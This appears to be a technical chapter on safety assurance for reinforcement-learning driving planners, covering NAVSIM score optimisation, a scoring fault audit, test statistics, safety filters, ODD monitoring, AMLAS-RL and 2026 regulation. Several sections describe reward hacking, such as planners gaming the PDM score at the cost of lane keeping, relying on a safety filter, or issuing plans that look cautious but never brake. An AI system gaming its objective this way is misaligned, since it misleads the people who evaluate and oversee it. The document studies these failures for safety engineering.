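A benchmark score is weaker evidence about a planner that was trained to optimise it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners before and after optimisation for the PDM score (NAVSIM's product of safety gates and a weighted average) or related objectives, and also measures behaviour that the score leaves out. The table gives scores out of 100. Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes, so lower is better.

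| Planner | Optimisation | PDM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | Reinforcement learning on the score | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, large | Reinforcement learning on the score | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| NoRD | Reinforcement learning on the score | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
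| Qwen-Drive | Reinforcement learning on a variant | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | Version upgrade with reinforcement learning | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| GTRS-Dense | Learning from reward scores | 89.3 → 90.3 | 98.5 → 98.1 | 87.5 → 86.6 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | Search for high predicted scores while driving | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.9 → 96.5 | 84.9 → 84.0 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

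The PDM score rose in every row, although TOAD's gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The lane-keeping and driving-direction scores both fell in the same six of the seven rows, though Qwen-Drive's drop in driving direction may be due to chance.

The score gives no weight to driving direction. To confirm this, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything the score measures, except that one trajectory in each pair drove against the traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The two scores in a pair differed by an average of only 0.002 on the 100-point scale. Optimising for this score can therefore make a planner less likely to obey the solid line in the van example.

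Optimisation doesn't always have this effect. NoRD improved on all three extra measures. It started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement, and it chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving. That restriction may have helped preserve its driving behaviour, but the study did not test this.

Comfort is part of the score but has little influence on it, because NAVSIM's comfort check failed in only 0.14% of evaluations. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised another planner's score by 3.4 points with replayed traffic and 6.7 with reactive traffic, but the planner's average peak jerk also rose.

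NAVSIM also smooths a plan before scoring it, because a simulated controller tracks the planned path. In the small ReCogDrive model, reinforcement learning raised the average peak planned acceleration from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A jerky plan therefore barely lowers the score if the controller can smooth it out.

The team then let five of the planners replan every half second for four seconds, in 288 difficult scenes. In one version a controller tracked each plan, and in the other the car moved exactly as planned. The table shows how much optimisation changed the PDM score:

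| Planner | With a tracking controller | Exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, large | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | +7.3 | +9.3 |

For three planners, the gain became a loss. In an earlier run with exact execution, 83% of the optimised Qwen-Drive planner's plans predicted that the car would slow down. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment. If the taxi did this behind the van, each plan would show it braking but it might never stop, and a tester who looked only at single plans would miss the fault.

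A real car has a controller, so the first column is closer to real driving. But the car's controller differs from the simulator's, and the study does not identify which part of the smoothing improved the three planners' results. The test should use the controller that will run in the vehicle.

### The NAVSIM audit

A scoring program can also contain faults unrelated to training. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that drives straight ahead and ignores all other road users. Under one installation of NAVSIM 2.2, its extended PDM score over 12,146 scenes was 79.6. The recorded human drives scored 74.0, and PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored 67.1. A second blind planner, which did follow the route, scored 79.2.

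A numerical fault and a reasonable rule combined to cause this. NAVSIM estimates speeds from the planned positions before it simulates a drive. In this installation, the estimate could be so wrong that the simulated car ended up kilometres off the road. The human drive went through the same calculation and failed too. Because NAVSIM excuses a planner for breaking any rule that the human also broke, nearly all the failures for leaving the road, driving the wrong way or leaving the lane became passes. The exemption mostly did not affect the collision checks, but these rarely caught the fault because a car kilometres off the road is seldom near anyone it could hit.

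The fault disappeared when Wei and colleagues ran the same scoring code with different versions of its software libraries. On 450 scenes, the human drives then scored 98.8 and the blind planner 12.5. Replacing only the faulty numerical step also put the blind planner last.

The audit covers one software configuration, and its findings are not meant to apply to the official leaderboard. Researchers rarely list the numerical libraries behind their published results, so nobody can tell how many of those results the fault affected.

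The conflict-scene test has the same weakness because it excuses any violation that also occurs in the reference drive. If a simulator fault makes both drives fail, the test classifies every violation as unavoidable. Testers can guard against this by publishing the share of excused violations and including a blind planner, which should rank last.

### What crash-free kilometres prove

Even a sound test can't show that rare failures never happen, but it can put a limit on their rate. If crashes occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $n$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

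$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the taxi crashes less than once per 500,000 km, the operator needs it to drive 1.5 million km without a crash. One crash raises the requirement to about 2.4 million km. The same formula applies to the conflict scenes, so if 1,000 scenes of one type contain no needless break, the operator can conclude only that the rate of needless breaks is below about 0.3%.

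A good taxi can easily fail this test. If it crashes on average once per million kilometres, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million kilometres without a crash. A longer test that allows some crashes is fairer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for the length. The test would need to cover about ten million kilometres for a taxi exactly at the limit to have a 5% chance of passing and one with half that crash rate to have an 80% chance.

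The distance counts for one software version. Retraining can change behaviour anywhere, so the old kilometres support the new version only if the operator can show that the two drive alike where it matters. The kilometres must also represent the whole ODD. Driving 1.5 million of them on dry afternoons says little about wet nights. (A safety case that uses the figure has to state both conditions.)

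### Sampling the operational design domain

Wiesbrock uses an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to illustrate why samples need to be representative. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

The proposed remedy is an ODD description that also contains probabilities. The designer divides the ODD into classes, such as wet road with strong wind, ideally until the system's failure rate is about the same throughout each class. Because listing a probability for every combination of conditions would be impractical, the designer specifies how common each condition is by itself and how the conditions depend on each other, and software calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can then sample scenes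 in realistic proportions.

They can also correct the proportions afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the taxi needlessly breaks the clearance rule in 0.1% of dry scenes and 1% of wet ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives 0.55%. If the road is wet 10% of the time, the rate in service is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.19\%$$

This correction lets testers include many conflict scenes without overstating how common they are. But it can't supply evidence for a class with hardly any tests, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. The report's example is an automatic train, whose surroundings are simpler than a city street, and the report doesn't show that anyone could estimate the probabilities well enough for a robotaxi.

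A system can meet a requirement on average and still perform unacceptably for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million, so if the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the target. The requirement should therefore apply to each group separately. For the robotaxi, it should also apply separately to cyclists and to wet nights.

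### Simulating rare events

Plain simulation spends nearly all its time on uneventful drives. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then gives them less weight in the result. If a condition has probability $p$ on the road and $q$ in the simulation, each crash under that condition counts as $p/q$ crashes.

Suppose an oncoming driver approaches the van at 90 km/h in one encounter out of 10,000, and the taxi crashes in 2% of those cases. The risk is two crashes per million encounters. Plain simulation would need about 50 million encounters to observe 100 crashes. If the simulator makes half the oncoming drivers this fast, 10,000 encounters are enough. Each crash then counts as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, and the estimate is

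$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

with a standard error of about 10%. (All these figures are illustrative.)

The small error is misleading if the taxi can also crash for other reasons. The other 5,000 encounters involve ordinary drivers, and with no crash among them, the upper bound on the crash risk in ordinary traffic is $3/5{,}000$, or 600 per million, which is 300 times the estimated risk from fast drivers. Importance sampling measures a known danger efficiently but doesn't rule out unknown ones. It also relies on the simulated drivers behaving like real ones, and the behaviour benchmark shows how much drivers' behaviour can change a collision rate.

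Another method, *splitting*, estimates the crash risk in stages. The simulator saves the runs in which the taxi gets within two seconds of a collision and restarts many copies from there, then does the same at one second. If 1% of runs reach the first stage, 1% of those reach the second and 2% of those crash, the risk is again two in a million. Splitting works when danger builds up gradually, but it helps little when a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, because nothing in the earlier stages distinguishes that run from the others.

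### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification of a neural network aims to prove a property for every input in a given range. The basic method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take one artificial neuron that computes a braking command from the speed $v$ and the distance $d$ to the van:

$$b = \max(0,\; 0.1v - 0.02d)$$

For speeds from 10 to 14 m/s and distances from 20 to 30 metres, the lowest possible value is $1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and the highest is $1.4 - 0.4 = 1.0$. This proves that the taxi brakes at every speed and distance in these ranges.

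In a deep network, these ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, because the method ignores that many neurons depend on the same inputs. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Researchers have used exact methods to prove properties of networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Newer tools can handle much larger networks if the inputs vary only slightly.

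A driving policy is harder to verify. The small planner in the behaviour benchmark has about 614,000 parameters, receives 1,151 numbers at every step and has a memory of earlier steps. A verifier might prove that the planner never steers left in one van scene while the oncoming car is between 60 and 70 metres away. That would be useful, but it would cover only one decision in one family of scenes.

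The taxi's priorities concern whole drives, so a proof must also model the car and everyone else's possible reactions, and the ranges widen with every step. There appears to be no published proof that a neural planner keeps a priority order throughout a city ODD. Proving that a short, fixed rule blocks a dangerous action is much easier because it doesn't require analysing the network's internals.

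## Run-time safeguards and the safety case

A safety filter is a fixed rule that checks every action the planner proposes and replaces any that would break a stated safety condition. Engineers add one because neither the reward function nor any practical amount of testing can show that the planner will follow its intended priorities on every drive.

### How a safety filter works

The filter always keeps a *fallback manoeuvre* in reserve, usually braking to a stop, that it has already found to be safe. At every step it goes through the same routine:

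1. Take the planner's proposed action and work out where the taxi would be one step later.
2. Plan a fallback manoeuvre from that position.
3. Check whether this fallback would avoid every other road user, whatever they do within stated limits.
4. If it would, carry out the proposed action and store the new fallback. Otherwise, discard the proposal and carry out the fallback stored at the previous step.

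If the taxi starts with a safe fallback, it will always have one, because it carries out an action only after finding a safe fallback from the resulting position. The argument doesn't depend on how the planner chose the action, so it holds even for a badly trained network.

Engineers can do the check in step 3 with either of two filters. An RSS-based filter compares each gap with the required RSS distance. For an oncoming car, that distance is the sum of both stopping distances, so it is long enough only if the other driver brakes too. A reachability-based filter doesn't need the other driver to cooperate. It computes every place the oncoming car could reach at each moment, given limits on its speed and acceleration, and rejects any fallback that enters one of them.

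Suppose the taxi can see 120 metres of empty oncoming lane past the van. A reachability-based filter has to assume that a car is just out of sight, travelling at the highest speed the filter allows for, say 20 m/s. During the five seconds of the pass, that car covers 100 metres and the taxi covers 20, so 120 metres is just enough. If the taxi could see only 110 metres, the filter would hold it behind the van. (These figures are illustrative.)

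The fallback has to change during the pass. While the taxi is behind the van, it can brake. Once it is beside the van, braking would leave it stopped in the oncoming lane, so the only fallback is to finish the pass. The filter therefore has to check the whole pass before the taxi commits to it.

Some designs also use the filter in training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) mentions a framework called SARL, which applies RSS limits to the planner's decisions in training and on the road.

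### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the filter's assumptions are true. If a driver comes round the bend at 25 m/s instead of the assumed 20, the two cars will collide after about four seconds unless one of them brakes. The designer could raise the assumed speed to 40 m/s, but the taxi would need to see 220 metres of empty road, so on most city streets it would never pass the van.

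The filter also relies on perception to detect every road user, and on the taxi braking as hard as the calculation assumes. If the filter assumes 4 m/s², it will be wrong on snow, where the earlier friction coefficient of 0.2 limits braking to about 2 m/s² and the braking distance doubles. Approximations inside the filter can also invalidate the guarantee, as coarse rounding did in Gu's simulations. The 100 runs with finer settings had no failures, but this rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

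### What a filter leaves open

A filter against collisions does not enforce the taxi's lower priorities. If an oncoming car is 130 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, the reachability check allows the pass. When the pass ends, the car is 41 metres away, but the taxi's clearance rule requires 71 metres. The filter might also let the taxi pass very close to the van or wait behind it for hours, since neither necessarily causes a collision.

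Adding every rule to the filter would not solve this. A filter that forbids both crossing the line and staying blocked behind the van has no permitted action if the van doesn't move. Someone would have to rank the rules inside the filter, which would turn it into a second planner that also has to set priorities.

Frequent interventions are a problem in themselves. If the filter rejects one decision in 1,000, a planner that makes five decisions a second triggers the filter six times in a 20-minute ride. Passengers would feel each sudden stop, and a driver close behind might not react in time.

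The hybrid planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* isn't strictly a filter, but it gives some idea of the trade-off between caution and arrivals. In rule-based traffic, it had almost four fewer arrivals than the learned planner alone for every at-fault collision it avoided. This may be a good exchange for a robotaxi, but the operator should know the ratio before choosing the filter's limits.

Training with the filter switched on can also teach the planner to rely on it, because reckless proposals then score almost as well as sensible ones. Suppose the planner proposes pulling out in front of an oncoming car. Without the filter, this ends in a crash half the time and loses 50 points on average. With the filter, the taxi brakes instead and loses only 0.1 points for a second's delay.

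A planner that learns to rely on the filter removes much of the benefit of having two layers. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter misses one reckless proposal in 1,000. If the planner makes such a proposal in one pass out of 100,000, a dangerous action gets through once in 100 million passes. If the planner has learned to rely on the filter and makes one in every 100 passes, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000. The designer can deduct points for each intervention and test the planner in simulation with the filter switched off. But the deduction is part of the reward and needs the same checks as any other term, because a planner can also avoid interventions by never setting off.

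### Detecting the edge of the ODD

Because the filter's assumptions hold only within the ODD, the taxi must detect when it is about to leave. Shakeri describes the ODD in a form that software can check during driving. Each attribute, such as road type, has a value at a given time and place, so each statement in the ODD specification is true or false there. The taxi is inside its ODD if every statement is true. With a map and a weather forecast, it can run the same test for a street it will reach in two minutes. The European Union's draft rules on automated driving required this kind of anticipation, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

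The limits are hard to choose, and the attributes are hard to measure. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from what could go wrong in an automated parking system. They trace a failure to detect an obstacle, for example, back to conditions such as fog, darkness or rain, and divide each condition into measurable ranges. Heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest fog class covers visibility below 60 metres.

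A decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from simulated drives, then refines the limits. The published example shows why an engineer should read such rules before using them. One rule puts the car outside its ODD above 43.79 km/h, while another, for otherwise compatible conditions, puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if rain is limited. A third accepts dim vehicle lights and rejects brighter ones when the sun is low. These rules probably reflect chance patterns in the simulated data.

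Their run-time monitor combines uncertainty about the object detector, its training data and the surroundings in a *Bayesian network*, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. It produces an average safety estimate and a variance that shows how uncertain the estimate is. Here is a much simpler version for the robotaxi. Suppose the detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in dry daylight and 99% on a wet night, and the sensors give a 70% probability to the worse conditions. The expected detection rate is

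$$0.3 \times 0.999 + 0.7 \times 0.990 = 0.9927$$

with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the safety case requires 0.995, the taxi should slow down or stop, even though it isn't sure that conditions are bad. (The numbers are illustrative.)

To estimate whether the planner can handle a scene, which a perception score like this doesn't measure, engineers can train several copies of the network that predicts the return and measure how much their predictions differ. Large differences suggest that the scene is unlike anything in training. Small differences are weaker evidence that the planner can handle the scene, because all the copies learned from the same simulator and reward and can make the same mistake.

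False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. With one check a second and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a taxi would make an unnecessary stop about every three hours, and a fleet of 500 would make one every 20 seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row removes most isolated errors, but during those three seconds a taxi at 50 km/h travels 42 metres. This requirement also doesn't help if a dirty lens causes all three alarms.

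### Reaching a safe stop

If snow starts to fall as the taxi approaches the van, the taxi should first slow to about 37 km/h, so that it can stop on snow within the 32 metres it needs from 50 km/h on a wet road. It can then look for a place to stop.

Stopping behind the van is the quickest option, but it blocks the lane and leaves the passenger in traffic. A parking bay 200 metres further on is better if the taxi can reach it safely. Choosing between them requires a separate priority order that gives no weight to reaching the destination and treats the risk of driving on as increasing with distance.

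The team also has to decide which software carries out the stop. If snow never appeared in training, the planner is least reliable when the taxi needs it to stop safely. The team can train and test the planner in conditions slightly beyond the ODD, or hand control to a simple rule-based controller that only slows down, follows the lane and parks. In either case, the tests must include the stop itself.

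UN regulators call the end state of such a manoeuvre a *mitigated risk condition*. The open questions in a British paper of September 2026, listed on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, still included how to define this condition, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards.

### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

Filters, monitors and test results need an argument connecting them to a claim about safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment. The AMLAS method, from the University of York, has six stages. Each provides a reusable pattern for part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

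AMLAS focuses on learning from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learner instead produces its own data by acting, so Imrie's group adapted the method as AMLAS-RL. They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in eight unsafe zones. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

| Stage | Work on the delivery vehicle | Evidence about the reward |
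|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Require arrival in at least 60% of missions, at most 20 steps in unsafe zones and collisions in at most 10% | None yet, since these requirements should not depend on the technology |
| 2. Safety requirements | Mark the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as conflicting with the goal | A list of the conflicts that the reward or separate costs must settle |
| 3. Data management | Write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification | Which situations training will produce; reward totals show only whether learning succeeds or settles |
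| 4. Model learning | Write the reward, train the policy and run 1,000 test missions | The full formula and the reasons for it, in a development log |
| 5. Model verification | Have a separate team test random and difficult scenes | Results on measures other than the reward, and scenes that could expose loopholes |
| 6. Deployment | Plan tests of the whole delivery system | A log of failures as sequences of states, which can reveal a learned loophole |

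The reward in Stage 4 pays for getting closer to the goal and subtracts a cost:

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The intended penalty $c_t$ is 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The published formula lists these penalties as negative numbers and then subtracts them, which would add 10 to the reward for a collision. The low collision rate suggests that this is a printing error, but a safety case must include the formula the team actually used.

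| Test | Arrived | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Random verification, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starting near the obstacle, 250 missions | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model check based on 5,000 runs | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to Stage 3. The independent tests found a weakness that the internal tests had missed, which is a good argument for keeping the two teams separate.

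The passes are less convincing than they look. With 1,000 missions, the arrival rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so 60.2% does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the reported figure of 15.94 is an average. It would be the same if a quarter of missions spent 60 steps there and the rest averaged 1.25. The model check also has a labelling error. Taken literally, the published formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions.

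The reward may explain the low arrival rate. About a third of the internal missions ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, presumably because the vehicle ran out of energy. But successful missions finished with 161 units left on average, so the vehicles in the unfinished missions probably got stuck rather than narrowly running out. The reward has no term for time or energy, so a vehicle that stops short of the goal gets no further penalty for staying there.

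Imrie's group also acknowledges a problem with the order of the stages. In Stage 3 the team decides what the training data must cover, and in Stage 4 it writes the reward. But the reward affects which situations the learner explores, and so changes the data. Suppose the robotaxi's team raises the penalty for too little clearance. The taxi stops squeezing past vans, so later training contains few close passes. The coverage report from the previous training run is then no longer valid, so the team has to count the scenes again after every change to the reward. Imrie and colleagues leave the question of how far the two stages overlap to future work.

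### The argument for one claim

For the robotaxi, one claim in the safety case might be that it crosses the solid line only when the gap in oncoming traffic is clear. The argument needs at least five steps:

| Step | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The required gap is long enough | Stopping distances for each road condition | The 71 metres apply to a dry road; the wet-road limits give about 90 |
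| The reward favours waiting when the gap is too short | Hand calculations and model checking | The discount or end conditions change the result |
| The trained planner waits | Conflict scenes with several kinds of traffic | Real drivers behave differently |
| The filter blocks a crossing that the planner gets wrong | A proof, and tests with deliberate planner errors | The filter checks only for collisions, not the full gap |
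| The taxi detects oncoming vehicles early enough | Recorded drives on wet nights, on bends and behind tall vans | A vehicle is hidden, or the sensors misjudge its speed |

Detection is the weakest step because the planner and the filter both depend on it. To keep the required gap, the taxi must detect a car travelling at 70 km/h from 188 metres away, but the van may hide the car.

Suppose the planner wrongly pulls out in 0.3% of encounters and the filter misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two failures are independent, three bad crossings occur per million encounters. Suppose also that the taxi fails to detect the oncoming car in one encounter out of 10,000. Neither the planner nor the filter can react to a car that isn't in its data, so these missed detections could cause up to 100 bad crossings per million encounters. Improving the reward would hardly change the total, but a separate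 sensor for the filter, or a rule against passing when the view is short, would reduce it much more.

Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to demand less of a learned component if a conventional one provides redundancy. That is a good reason to build a filter, but here the filter justifies weaker requirements only for planner errors, not for missed vehicles. AMLAS also takes the system-level safety requirements as given, so the wider safety case has to justify the 71 metres.

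### Regulation in late 2026

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. It voted separately on two sets of rules with the same requirements, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One set falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition.

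The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026) gives members six months to object, and the regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides whether and how to adopt the rules.

The rules contain little that an engineer could copy into a reward. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft for the 1998 agreement, quotes requirements that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it should aim to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions. The draft sets no numerical performance limits. It also doesn't settle the earlier dispute over fault, because it doesn't specify whether a car may cause a minor collision to avoid a severe one that would be somebody else's fault. Connected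 Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that overall performance must at least match that of a "competent and careful human driver".

The draft of Regulation No. 185 has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic, for which GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed guidance. A taxi that waited all day behind an abandoned van would have difficulty complying with that paragraph, so a manufacturer has reason to make the handling of blockages a separate requirement.

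The manufacturer must also describe the ODD, including its geographical limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, and must have a safety case, an audited safety management system and a way to monitor vehicles in service. For that monitoring, the European Commission tested possible warning indicators on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance separated crashes from normal driving slightly better than time to collision, scoring 0.883 against 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

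Sidley reports that the draft mandates no particular technology, so it cannot prescribe a reward function. A reward function can still serve as evidence in the safety case, and regulators may take more interest in how developers train their systems. In October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need separate rules, because investigators struggle to find the cause of these systems' errors. The Netherlands proposed a management system covering data, model development and changes to AI models, which would naturally include changes to a reward function.

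The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), include sections on driving at the limits of the ODD, on failures and on the minimal risk manoeuvre. Some of their test scenarios come from an analysis of the ODD.

The United States has no comparable federal regulation, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against existing safety standards. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its own law. The federal road-safety agency NHTSA is instead revising its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, behavioural competencies and compliance with the traffic laws of different jurisdictions.

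In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its maker intends it for. The Act's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Three industry standards give more detailed help with the safety case, though none of them prescribes the terms or weights of a reward:

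- *UL 4600* sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, including the ODD and what happens when the vehicle leaves it. It does not set a pass mark for driving.
- *ISO 21448* deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor cannot see far enough or the specified behaviour is unsuitable. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and try to reduce the number of unknown ones. A reward that makes squeezing past the van attractive fits this description well.
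- *ISO/PAS 8800* covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from requirements and data to the assurance argument. A team that uses reinforcement learning has to work out how its guidance on data applies to experience that the planner generates for itself.
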